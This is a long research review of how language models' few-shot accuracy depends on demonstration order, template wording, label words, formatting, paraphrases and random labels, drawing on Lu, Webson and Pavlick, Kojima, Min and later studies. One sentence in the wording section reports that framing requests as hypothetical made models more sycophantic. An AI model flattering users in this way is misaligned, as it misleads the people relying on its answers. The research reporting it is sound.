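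Order seems to affect accuracy most when a model can do a task but not reliably. A model that cannot do the task at all stays near chance in every order, and one that has mastered it stays near its ceiling. If this is right, a larger model is still sensitive to order, but on harder tasks, so a test on film reviews will not detect it.

### Choosing an order without labels

Finding the best order by trying them all would require labelled examples that few-shot prompting is supposed to spare people from collecting. Lu and colleagues therefore had the model write its own test inputs by giving it each of the 24 prompts and letting it continue the text. This produced new inputs in the style of the demonstrations, such as invented film reviews. They discarded the labels the model wrote, since these could be wrong, and pooled the inputs into what they called a probing set.

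Without correct labels they could not measure accuracy on this set, but they could measure how lopsided the predictions were. Their score, GlobalE, is the entropy of the predicted labels:

GlobalE = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of probing inputs to which the model, prompted with a given order, assigns label v. Suppose there are ten inputs and two labels. With base-2 logarithms, which give the result in bits:

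- A 9-to-1 split scores −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits.
- A 5-to-5 split scores −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit.

The method keeps the four orders with the highest scores. The scores don't depend on whether the predictions are right, so a model that labelled the inputs by coin toss would score close to 1 bit. The method also assumes that the probing inputs are fairly evenly divided between the classes. It works only because these models usually failed by making lopsided predictions.

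A second score, LocalE, averages the entropy of the model's probabilities on each input, on the theory that very high confidence on every input probably means the model isn't working as intended. This also penalizes models that are confident and correct. A model that gives 99% to the right label every time, on inputs evenly divided between two labels, scores 1 bit on GlobalE but only 0.08 on LocalE. LocalE's average relative gain across the eleven datasets was 9.6%, compared with 13% for GlobalE.

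A relative gain of 13% would raise an average accuracy of 60% to about 68%. The gain depended heavily on model size. The figures below are averages of the accuracies that Lu and colleagues report over the eleven datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of the best four orders for each set of demonstrations, chosen using the correct labels.

| Model | All orders | Orders chosen by GlobalE | Best four orders |
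|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.8B | 57.5 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 61.8 | 69.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 62.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 80.6 | 81.7 | 84.2 |

GlobalE closed about 65% of the gap between an average order and the best ones on the 0.8B GPT-2, but only about 29% on GPT-3 175B. The figures in the last column are somewhat too high because Lu and colleagues chose the best orders using the same test examples they scored them on. Most of the gain at 175B came from Subj (71.2% to 76.3%) and CB (75.1% to 79.9%). Lu and colleagues call GlobalE a safe option that brings a marginal improvement at worst, but it lowered the 175B model's accuracy by 1.2 points on two datasets and the smallest GPT-2's by 3.1 points on TREC.

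GlobalE beat the simplest alternative, holding back half of the four labelled demonstrations and using them to compare orders. On SST-2 with the 1.5B GPT-2, the holdout approach raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.4%, and GlobalE raised it to 81.8%.

In June 2021, Kumar and Talukdar's *Reordering Examples Helps during Priming-based Few-Shot Learning* reported that order was also key for RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in blanks rather than continuing text. They searched over orders of ten examples with a genetic algorithm, which recombines the best candidates over many rounds, and found that two examples in the right order could be enough for competitive accuracy on sentiment and NLI. They chose the final order using a second labelled set as large as the first.

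### Were the published scores really few-shot?

Kumar and Talukdar's extra labelled set was small for the time. In May 2021, Perez, Kiela and Cho objected in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that most few-shot results depended on far more labelled data than the demonstrations in the prompt. Brown and colleagues, for example, had tried different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations to improve GPT-3's accuracy on validation data. Perez and colleagues called this tuned few-shot learning and argued that it should not count as few-shot. In true few-shot learning, a person with five labelled examples has to choose the prompt using only those five.

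"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" (2021) tested how well a prompt can be chosen using only five labeled examples. It covered nine models, from a version of GPT-2 with 82 million parameters to GPT-3 175B, and the 41 types of fact in LAMA, with about 12 candidate prompts for each type. The main selection method was leave-one-out cross-validation, in which the model predicts each example from the other four and the prompt with the lowest average error is chosen. The other method, based on minimum description length, predicts each example only from those before it. Because order affects the result, the results are averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples.

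The prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, as identified with held-out data, and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With GPT-3 175B, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice. Selection also had about a 27% chance of choosing a prompt that performed roughly 13% worse than an average one. Neither more computation nor using up to 40 labelled examples instead of five clearly helped.

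The same problem affected prompt-based fine-tuning. ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on the SuperGLUE benchmark, averaged 77.2% with the best settings, but 73.0% to 73.4% when Perez and colleagues chose the settings using only the 32 training examples. The lower results fall below the published scores of two older methods ADAPET had appeared to beat, PET (74.1%) and iPET (76.8%), though those scores may also have benefited from tuning.

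A tuned score is fine as evidence of what a model can do with a good prompt, but it overstates what someone would get from a handful of examples and no other data. It also cannot fairly be compared with the score of a model fine-tuned on the same handful. Lu and colleagues' figures suggest that the overstatement from choosing the order alone could be large or trivial. On SST-2, the best four orders beat the average by 11.8 points with GPT-3 2.7B (89.8% against 78.0%) but by only 0.8 points with GPT-3 175B. Published scores from small models, or on tasks that large models found hard, therefore deserve the most suspicion.

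GlobalE was meant to solve this problem, since it needs no labels. But it falls slightly short of the strict rules that Perez and colleagues propose. Lu and colleagues kept four orders rather than one or ten because preliminary experiments showed stable performance with four, and Perez and colleagues would count every labelled example used in that decision.

### Order sensitivity in 2025 and 2026

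*Order Matters* (November 2025) found that accuracy usually varies less with example order in newer models, and tends to vary less in larger ones. Some newer models are still sensitive to order, though. On DBPedia, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.6% over 128 random orders, while the order that did best on separate labelled data scored 63.7%. The GPT-5 in the abstract is GPT-5 Nano, whose standard deviation on DBPedia was 6.1 points. The paper did not test full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model, so little can be concluded from it about the strongest models, even those of 2025.

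The paper's method for finding a good order also has the problem that Perez and colleagues raised. It tests many orders on labelled development data, and 16 to 32 orders were enough to get within 2% of the best possible accuracy on classification tasks. But the tests used 1,000 labelled examples, or about 250 at the least, to order between 8 and 28 demonstrations. Anyone with 250 labelled examples could put far more than 28 of them in the prompt of a current model.

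Other evidence suggests that order matters little. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports a standard deviation across orders of about 11% of the mean loss on classification and regression tasks, and treats it as minor. Loss depends on the probability a model gives the right answer, so this figure cannot be compared directly with changes in accuracy.

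In long prompts, the effect of example order depends on the type of task. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, the spread in accuracy between orders stayed low for classification but grew with the number of worked solutions, both in an ordinary model and in one trained to reason at length. This may be because a worked solution teaches a procedure, and an easier procedure may help with a harder one that follows it. Arranging 64 demonstrations so that each resembled the one before raised accuracy by up to 5.4 points on one mathematics task.

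Methods for choosing an order have not kept up with these longer prompts. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that most of these methods need a fixed list of possible labels, so they can't handle open-ended answers, and that the number of orders grows factorially. Four demonstrations have 24 possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800.

### Why order matters to the model

Pham, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, looked inside the models for the cause of this sensitivity to order. They put sets of five demonstrations in every order and compared the prompts' vectors at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word. Prompts with the same first demonstration had similar vectors. Sharing the last demonstration also made the vectors similar, though usually less so, and the middle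 demonstrations mattered least. The pattern appeared in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-2.5.

They attribute the first position's influence to the causal mask, which lets each token in these models draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The first tokens therefore feed into many more later tokens than the last ones do. To test this explanation, they trained small models with and without the mask, and the first tokens had an outsized influence only in the models with it. The influence of the last tokens depended on both the mask and how the model encodes position, in a way they could not fully explain.

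They also prove that, in an idealized and very deep model, any two prompts with the same first token end up with the same final vector. If every demonstration starts with "Review:", all orders share their first token, so the theorem, taken literally, wrongly implies that order makes no difference. It is better support for the general influence of a prompt's opening than for the effect of putting a particular demonstration first.

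The finding does shrink the search. Choosing and ordering four demonstrations out of six gives 360 possible prompts, but if the first demonstration matters most, six prompts are enough, one for each possible opening. On six tasks with Qwen-2.5-14B, this averaged 89.6%, against 88.3% for the full search and 85.0% for random prompts. For each question, they picked the prompt that made the model most confident. They credit this criterion to Lu and colleagues, but Lu and colleagues' LocalE selects the orders that make the model least confident, though it scores each order over a whole set of inputs, not for one question.

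Influence at the start of the prompt is compatible with recency bias, because a vector can depend mostly on the opening while the last label still decides between nearly tied answers. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three newer models with three to four billion weights. They identified about two dozen attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that lower the probability of whichever label came last. With these heads disabled, the models were biased towards the most recent label. Models of this kind therefore still have a recency bias, but also a mechanism that largely cancels it.

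### Where the demonstrations go, and how many

Prompts for chat models have a system message, which holds general instructions, and a user message, which holds the question. Demonstrations can go in either, a choice that did not exist for GPT-3. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) placed the same block of five demonstrations at the start or end of either message. They tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on eight tasks.

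Demonstrations at the very start did best on average, but the best place differed between models and tasks, so the paper advises users to test the placement rather than rely on a default. Its statistical tests support the simpler conclusion that demonstrations should go before the question. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the three positions before the question all averaged about 69%, with no significant difference between them, while the position after the question averaged 45%. The drop is not very surprising, since a solved example rather than the question then comes right before the model's answer. Without any demonstrations the models averaged only 33.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. That is lower than I would expect from models of up to 72 billion weights, and the demonstrations may have helped mainly by showing them how to format an answer.

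*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) supports that reading for reasoning tasks. With strong models, worked examples mostly aligned the output format, and prompts with no examples did as well or better in most settings, regardless of how many examples the other prompts included. Demonstrations still teach something on other tasks. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to track positions in a graph whose nodes were named after fruit, and answer without explanation. GPT-6.1-Terra improved substantially with demonstrations and passed 80% accuracy with 32.

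More examples do not always help. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, gave seven models up to 160 examples for sorting software requirements into types. On the larger of their two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly declined, DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral-7B kept improving. They added examples in order of similarity to the question, so the decline may be due to the later examples being less relevant rather than to the number of examples.

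Reasoning models can benefit from many more examples. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Qwen3-14B went from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry problems between 16 and 128 worked examples, whereas Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, could get worse with more examples. Even a recommendation for one model and task may not hold up, because the best number also depends on the rest of the prompt. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (Schoch and Ji, 2025) varied the number, choice and order of examples together and found that advice on how many to use often failed for other examples or orders. Whether one example worked better than none depended heavily on which example it was.

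## Irrelevant and misleading instructions that worked as well as proper ones

In September 2021, Webson and Pavlick tested deliberately bad prompt templates, and most of their models learned as fast from some of these as from templates with proper instructions. The instruction states the task, so one for the wrong task should lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues had already found that accuracy varied with the template, but all their templates were sensible ways of presenting a film review.

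### Five kinds of template

Their task was NLI, mostly on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%. One premise is "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet", with the hypothesis "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq". They wrote more than 30 templates in five categories:

- Instructive templates ask the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that", followed by the hypothesis.
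- Moderately misleading templates ask about a related task, such as "Can that be paraphrased as".
- Extremely misleading templates ask about an unrelated one, such as "Is this a sports news?"
- Irrelevant templates insert a sentence that has nothing to do with any task, such as "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities."
- Null templates add no words and simply join the premise and the hypothesis.

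Webson and Pavlick wrote the templates before running the main experiments, so they could not keep only the ones that supported their case. When they compared templates, "yes" always stood for entailment and "no" for non-entailment. They tested 13 pairs of label words in a separate experiment.

Most of the evidence comes from prompt-based fine-tuning. Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned ALBERT (a fill-in-the-blank model with 235 million weights), three sizes of T5 (up to 11 billion weights), and T0. T0 is an instruction-tuned T5 that its developers had trained on more than 60 datasets phrased as hundreds of hand-written prompts, none of them for NLI. The smaller models learned from 4 to 256 examples, with four random draws, and the 11-billion-weight models from 16.

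Only GPT-3 175B learned in context. Its prompts contained 16 demonstrations, the most that fitted into its input window. Each test pair had its own set of 16, so GPT-3 received far more than 16 labelled examples over the test. Cost and usage quotas limited Webson and Pavlick to one run per template.

### Results by model

The table gives median accuracy on RTE, in percent, with 16 examples, from Webson and Pavlick. GPT-3 was given the examples in its prompt, and the other three models were trained on them. T0++ is a version of T0 trained on more datasets.

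| Template category | GPT-3 175B | T5 11B | T0 11B | T0++ 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 65.3 | 66.8 | 79.4 | 83.2 |
| Irrelevant | 61.0 | 64.3 | 79.1 | 82.7 |
| Moderately misleading | 65.0 | 59.6 | 79.4 | 81.6 |
| Extremely misleading | 61.7 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 80.5 |
| Null | below 50 | 55.6 | 69.9 | 75.1 |

Irrelevant templates did about as well as instructive ones in the fine-tuned models, apart from a small gap in the 11B T5. ALBERT, trained on 32 examples, scored slightly higher with irrelevant templates (72.9%) than with instructive ones (70.2%). The pattern also held on ANLI, where ALBERT needed far more examples to learn anything and scored about 55.6% with either kind of template after 1,024 examples.

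The effect of misleading templates varied by model. ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5 did better with extremely misleading templates than with moderately misleading ones, while the two main T0 models did worse. Models usually did much worse with null templates than with any other kind. ALBERT, whose blank could go anywhere in the text, was sometimes an exception. With the blank between the premise and the hypothesis, it learned nearly as fast from 32 or more examples as it did with an average instruction.

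For GPT-3, only null templates differed significantly from instructive ones, but this is weak evidence that the other categories were equivalent to the instructive one. The medians for instructive and irrelevant templates are 4.3 points apart, which is a lot for a model only 15 points above chance. The averages are closer, at 64.7% and 62.6%. With ten templates in one category and five in the other, these figures are compatible with instructive templates being anywhere from about two points worse to about six points better. Webson and Pavlick acknowledge that the lack of a significant difference does not prove equality, and say their argument rests on the gaps being small. That argument is stronger for T0, where the gap was under half a point, than for GPT-3.

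Punctuation explains part of the success of the irrelevant templates. Webson and Pavlick had put the hypothesis in quotation marks and ended with a question mark in both the irrelevant and the instructive templates. When they removed these marks, ALBERT and T0 did much worse with irrelevant templates but not with instructive ones. A quoted sentence followed by a question mark may have led the models to judge the sentence, whatever came before it. T5, however, did no worse with irrelevant templates after the marks were removed, and somewhat better with instructive ones.

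### Zero-shot results

Zero-shot prompts test most directly whether the instruction matters, but most of the models could not do the task without examples. GPT-3 matched its published zero-shot score on RTE only with Brown and colleagues' exact prompt. With every other prompt, including sensible ones, it performed at chance, and Webson and Pavlick concluded that the published prompt was "highly cherry-picked". GPT-3 was therefore very sensitive to the wording of zero-shot prompts, but its scores did not separate good instructions from bad ones.

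T0++ was the only model for which all the template categories differed significantly. Its accuracy averaged 82.4% over the ten instructive templates, 73.1% over the moderately misleading ones, 63.5% over the extremely misleading ones and 57.7% over the irrelevant ones. This is roughly the order one would expect from a model that uses its instructions.

But there were exceptions. T0++ scored 77.6% on the RTE entailment task when the template asked "Is this grammatically correct?" All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that answered the question would say "yes" every time and score 52.7%. Webson and Pavlick note that T0++ did just as well with this template as with a proper one, "Are we justified in saying that". But that proper template scored 77.3%, the lowest of the ten instructive templates, and the best scored 86.6%. T0++ may also have read "correct" as "true", since one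 of the instructive templates asks whether the hypothesis is "definitely correct". It is harder to explain why T0++ scored 72.2% with a remark about Middle English inflections but 50.2% with the remark about zoning.

T0++ scored 48.4% with the misleading instruction "Is this French?". A model that always answered "no", the correct answer to that question, would score 47.3%, so T0++'s accuracy may well have been low because it was following the instruction.

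The same point applies to a preliminary test on the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a model decides what a pronoun refers to. With no examples, T0 did no better with proper questions than with absurd ones, such as whether the pronoun had married the person it might refer to. T0 scored exactly 63.46% on five of the eight absurd templates. It would get identical scores if it gave the same answer every time, and "no" is a sensible answer to most of these questions. The proper questions averaged about 62%, so T0 probably could not do the task even with proper instructions, and the test is weak evidence about whether it understood them.

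### Label words against templates

Changing the label words affected accuracy more than changing the template. Webson and Pavlick, testing only fine-tuned models, compared "yes" and "no" with near-synonyms such as "true" and "false", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and reversed pairs, where "no" meant entailment. With 32 examples and its best instructive template, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points lower when "yes" and "no" were reversed. The largest gap between template categories with 32 examples was 9.7 points.

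The label words could even matter more than the instruction. The 3-billion-parameter T0 learned much faster when prompted with an irrelevant question (whether the paragraph started with "the") and the answers "yes" and "no" than with the right question and the answers "cat" and "dog". Models also learned more slowly with near-synonyms such as "agree" and "disagree", needing up to 256 examples to do as well as with "yes" and "no".

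Webson and Pavlick regard it as a good sign that arbitrary and reversed label words slowed the models down, because it means the models were sensitive to the words' meanings, but they object to how large the effect was. Adults in a 2017 experiment reached 60% accuracy on an arbitrary mapping within 18 trials without verbal instructions, while many of the models with arbitrary label words struggled to reach 60% after 64 examples. The comparison is rough, since the adults only had to match shapes to larger or smaller quantities, which is easier than NLI.

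The effect of label words probably depends a great deal on the task. Gao, Fisch and Chen's RoBERTa lost only 1.2 points when "cat" and "dog" replaced "great" and "terrible" for film reviews. A pretrained model already separates good reviews from bad ones and only has to learn new names for them. On NLI it has to learn the distinction as well, and "yes" and "no" make this easier because people use them to confirm or deny what someone has just said. Fine-tuning can teach a model to disregard the template, which is the same for every training example, but not the label words, because it is trained to predict them.

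### Does this show that models do not understand instructions?

Webson and Pavlick argue that a human annotator who understands instructions should do better with a proper one than with an irrelevant remark or a misleading question. Most of the models did not, which "casts major doubts" on whether they understand prompts as people do. The paper considers two other explanations, lack of competence and lack of compliance.

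A model lacks competence if it understands the instruction but cannot do the task. Webson and Pavlick accept that this could explain the near-chance zero-shot results of models that were not instruction-tuned, and say they therefore concentrated on the few-shot results, where the models were competent. They also report that ALBERT, after training on RTE, transferred reasonably well to HANS. They offer this result, which they describe as preliminary, as an answer to the objection that all the models rely on shortcuts instead of reasoning about entailment, in which case a proper instruction could not help.

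A model lacks compliance if it understands an instruction but ignores it. Webson and Pavlick argue that this does not explain their results, because a model that ignored its prompts would do equally well with every category of prompt, and their models did not. Shortcuts in the data alone cannot explain the differences either, because all the templates came with the same training examples. Webson and Pavlick suggest that features of the template, such as punctuation, may interact with features of the examples.

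This rules out models that ignore the template entirely, but not models that use only part of it. A model could infer from the punctuation that it has to judge the last sentence, learn the rest of the task from the labelled examples, and ignore the question's content. People might do the same, since someone who has seen 16 solved examples can probably work out the task and ignore a sentence about zoning. Webson and Pavlick's expectations about how people would respond to these templates come from a thought experiment. The case that models treat instructions differently from people is stronger for misleading questions, because a person would be more likely to answer what was asked.

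The few-shot results show that a clear statement of the task was not the main reason prompts helped these models learn from a few examples, contrary to what many researchers had assumed. They do not show that the models were unable to use instructions, because the examples had already made the instructions redundant. The zero-shot results of T0++ are more direct evidence on this question, and they are mixed.

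Webson and Pavlick warn that because prompts look like instructions, people without technical knowledge may assume that a model is following them when it is not. They add that this "illusion of instruction following" could do more harm than having no instructions at all. Whatever the models understand, a user who gets a good answer from a badly worded instruction cannot tell whether the instruction had any effect.

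### A case where the instruction mattered

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues reported that wording had a large effect on accuracy. They gave text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor to GPT-3, arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith dataset with no demonstrations, and it answered 17.7% correctly. When they put "Let's think step by step" at the start of its answer, the model wrote out its reasoning first and scored 78.7%.

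They then tried 16 phrases in this position, using Webson and Pavlick's categories. These are some of the results:

| Category | Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructive | Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| Instructive | First, | 77.3 |
| Instructive | Let's think | 57.5 |
| Instructive | The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Misleading | Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Misleading | Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | 16.7 |
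| Misleading | By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |
| Irrelevant | By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5 |
| Irrelevant | It's a beautiful day. | 13.1 |
| None | | 17.7 |

All nine instructive phrases helped, while none of the misleading or irrelevant ones helped by more than about a point. This is the opposite of what happened on RTE. The main reason is probably that the model could rarely solve these problems without writing out the steps and had no examples to learn this from, so the phrase had to prompt it to write them out. On RTE, the models only had to work out which question to answer, which they could do from the labelled examples.

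Kojima and colleagues' results are still not clear evidence that the model understood the phrases as instructions. "First," doesn't ask for anything, yet it scored almost as high as the best full sentence. Each phrase was the start of an answer that the model had to continue, and "First," naturally begins a list of steps, unlike "It's a beautiful day." The model may have produced the reasoning just by continuing the kind of text it had been given. The misleading phrases are ambiguous for the same reason as "Is this French?" With "Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer," text-davinci-002 scored 18.7%, but a model that obeyed the instruction would also score badly.

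The phrase used to extract the final answer also had a large effect on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 12.7% with one phrase and 54.3% with the plainer "The answer is". The first score is far below chance, so most of the answers were probably in a form that the scoring program could not use. With step-by-step reasoning, the model scored 54.8% and 52.3% with the same two phrases, so the apparent 42-point gain from reasoning disappears with the plainer phrase. The choice of phrase made little difference on MultiArith.

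Kojima and colleagues also gave the model worked examples from the wrong task. Examples from a commonsense reasoning task raised its score on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half the gain from proper examples (39.0%). Both tasks are multiple-choice. On MultiArith, where the answer is a number, the same examples raised the score only from 17.7% to 27.0%, compared with 88.2% for proper ones. Kojima and colleagues took this as support for Min and colleagues' view that models use demonstrations largely to learn the answer format.

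### Format in newer models

Separators, capital letters and spacing carry even less information than an irrelevant instruction, but changing them has had some of the largest effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews tests of earlier models in which such changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the gap between the best and worst prompts was 45 points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between demonstrations could shift accuracy by 30 points. Webson and Pavlick had already noticed that GPT-3 did consistently better with a row of hash signs between demonstrations than with a line break.

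Part of the effect of format comes from how experimenters score the answers. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks, using ten formats and two scoring methods. The first method checks whether the answer the model writes matches the correct one after some tidying. The second takes the most probable of the possible answers, as most experiments did in 2021. Gemma 2 9B averaged 55% with the first method and 66% with the second, and its standard deviation across formats fell from about 16 points to about 1.5. All eight models varied more across formats when they wrote their answers.

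*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this explanation. It covers four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks, with five ways of specifying the answer format. Some models were much more sensitive to the format than others, and much of the difference in accuracy between formats came from answers that the scoring program could not read. A model that gives the right answer in the wrong form has failed to follow the format instruction rather than the task instruction.

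Seleznyov and colleagues also compared remedies. Batch calibration reduced the gap between the best and worst formats in six of the eight models and raised accuracy in all eight. But it assumes the classes are fairly balanced, and its performance dropped most when 90% of the inputs belonged to one class. Fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy more but reduced the gap in only one model.

The accuracy of well-specified prompts may depend less on style. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analyzed 132,000 prompt variations and found that prompts with higher average accuracy also varied less when the style changed. The steadier prompts tended to contain technical terms from the subject and explicit directions about what to do. This fits Kojima and colleagues' results better than Webson and Pavlick's, but the analysis was correlational, so it doesn't show whether adding such terms would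 make a poor prompt steadier.

### Rewording the question

Rewording the question itself has a smaller effect on average accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, keeping only those paraphrases that passed automatic checks for the same meaning. They tested 13 models, set to give the same answer to the same prompt each time so that any change came from the wording. Average accuracy usually changed by five percentage points or less. GPT-4.1 fell from 38.3% to 37.4% on the factual benchmark SimpleQA and from 94.0% to 89.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

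Accuracy can change little even when many individual results change. When Faghih and colleagues took GPT-3.5's most common result across the paraphrases, its accuracy on SimpleQA fell by only 2.3 points, but that result differed from the original on 21.8% of the questions. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which doesn't affect accuracy. Across all the models and benchmarks, up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results.

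The paraphrases may account for some of the drop on mathematics. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, asked the same thing as the original, so a few percent may have changed the problem. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 93.6% when Faghih and colleagues counted its most common result for each problem, almost the same as with the original wording. Either a few bad paraphrases per problem or occasional mistakes by the model would produce this pattern.

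In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respond to the grammatical pattern of a prompt instead of its meaning. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1 to 13 billion weights on facts about places, people and other subjects, giving each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. The models then scored 90% to 93% even when words in the template were replaced by their opposites, about the same as with the original wording. Accuracy on the original wording fell to between 40% and 51% when the pattern came from another subject. The paper gives the example of a model that answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but this was not typical, as the models were right only 13% to 24% of the time with random words in the same grammatical pattern.

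The evidence that this happens in commercial models is weaker. On one sentiment dataset, GPT-4o scored 69% with synonyms of templates that counted as familiar and 36% with synonyms of the others. But a template counted as familiar for a given input if the model had answered that input correctly with it, so its synonyms would usually do better too, whatever the reason the template worked. Shaib and colleagues call their GPT-4o results speculative because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model was trained on these templates.

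### Meaningless text before the question

*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, July 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the irrelevant templates. It put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of unchanged benchmark questions. Webson and Pavlick's irrelevant sentences replaced the instruction, so good accuracy looked suspicious. Here the task is still fully stated, and a good model should be unaffected.

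On average, most of the models were. But Zhang and colleagues also measured the change on each question by asking it 20 times with the made-up words and 20 times without. If Δᵢ is the change in the share of correct answers to question i, and there are N questions, then:

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

Suppose a model gets each of two questions right half the time. If the added text makes it always right on one and always wrong on the other, its accuracy stays at 50% but its instability is 50 points. A second measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average drop in accuracy on the tenth of questions hurt most. Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect, because a model's answers vary between attempts. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much of each figure came from this variation and subtracted it.

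The table gives their results in percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, with the models answering without extended reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
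| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's average did not change, although it did much worse on some questions and better on others. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of zero, so ambiguous questions do not seem to be the cause. Even ten tokens of made-up words had some effect. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning, and its accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks.

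Reasoning before answering reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Prompting GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. A low level of reasoning made GPT-5.4 much steadier, but going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. Training models to be more useful did not always help either. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 12B was far more accurate than the base model, but its worst-tail degradation was 40.7 points, compared with 24.5 for the base model.

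These results also show that Webson and Pavlick's 2021 comparison of accuracy across template categories could have missed effects of irrelevant text. Two templates can have the same accuracy while the model gets different questions right, so the remark about zoning may have affected the model's answers even though accuracy was the same.

Wording can also affect alignment evaluations, which measure behaviour such as dishonesty or flattery instead of correct answers. In a small mid-2026 test, researchers tried 26 variations of seven prompts on 14 models, and most results were too noisy to show a pattern. The clearest effect was that presenting a request as hypothetical made models more sycophantic. More capable models were less affected, but a few weak Llama models accounted for most of that trend.

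## Random labels in the demonstrations: the experiment of Min et al.

Webson and Pavlick's models could do without a proper instruction because they had labelled examples to learn the task from. Five months later, in February 2022, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much correct labels matter by replacing the labels in the demonstrations with random ones. Scores mostly fell by five points or less and usually stayed well above the same models' scores with no demonstrations. The paper, which appeared at EMNLP later that year, became the standard evidence that in-context learning does not depend on correct examples.

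### The design

The experiment compared three prompts for each test question: one with no demonstrations, one with 16 demonstrations and their gold labels, and one with 16 demonstrations whose labels Min and colleagues drew at random from the label space. Ordinary supervised training would fail in the third case, because random labels contain no information about the correct answers.

The 12 models reported in the paper are six models, each run with two scoring methods. Five of them are GPT-2 Large (774 million weights), GPT-J (6 billion), two fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion) and GPT-3 175B. The sixth, MetaICL, is GPT-2 Large trained further on a large collection of tasks. In each training step, according to *MetaICL* (2021), the model sees several labelled examples of one task and predicts the label of one more. MetaICL was therefore trained specifically to learn from demonstrations,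 and its weights stay fixed on new tasks.

Min et al. used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple choice, covering sentiment, paraphrase, NLI, hate speech, question answering and sentence completion. They repeated each test with five random draws of demonstrations, but to save money they ran GPT-3 and the 13B fairseq model on only six datasets, with three draws each. They measured multiple choice by accuracy and classification by macro-F1, which averages a score for each class so that a model cannot do well by always choosing the most common one.

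In a two-class task, each random label has a 50% chance of being right, so on average 8 of the 16 demonstrations are still labeled correctly. About 23% of such prompts have ten or more correct labels, and another 23% have six or fewer. The prompt doesn't indicate which labels are right, and over many draws the labels carry no information about which texts belong to which class. A prompt in which every label is wrong is a harder test, because with two classes it consistently demonstrates the reverse of the task. A model that learned from it would score far below chance.

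### Direct and channel scoring

Most of the classification experiments described so far used direct scoring, which compares how probable the label words are after the text. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) proposed the reverse in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*. Their method, channel scoring, measures how probable the text is after each label.

Take the review "A three-hour cinema master class" and the label phrases "It was great" and "It was terrible". Direct scoring asks which phrase is more likely after the review. Channel scoring asks whether the review is more likely after "It was great" or after "It was terrible". Bayes' rule connects the two:

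P(label | text) = P(text | label) × P(label) / P(text)
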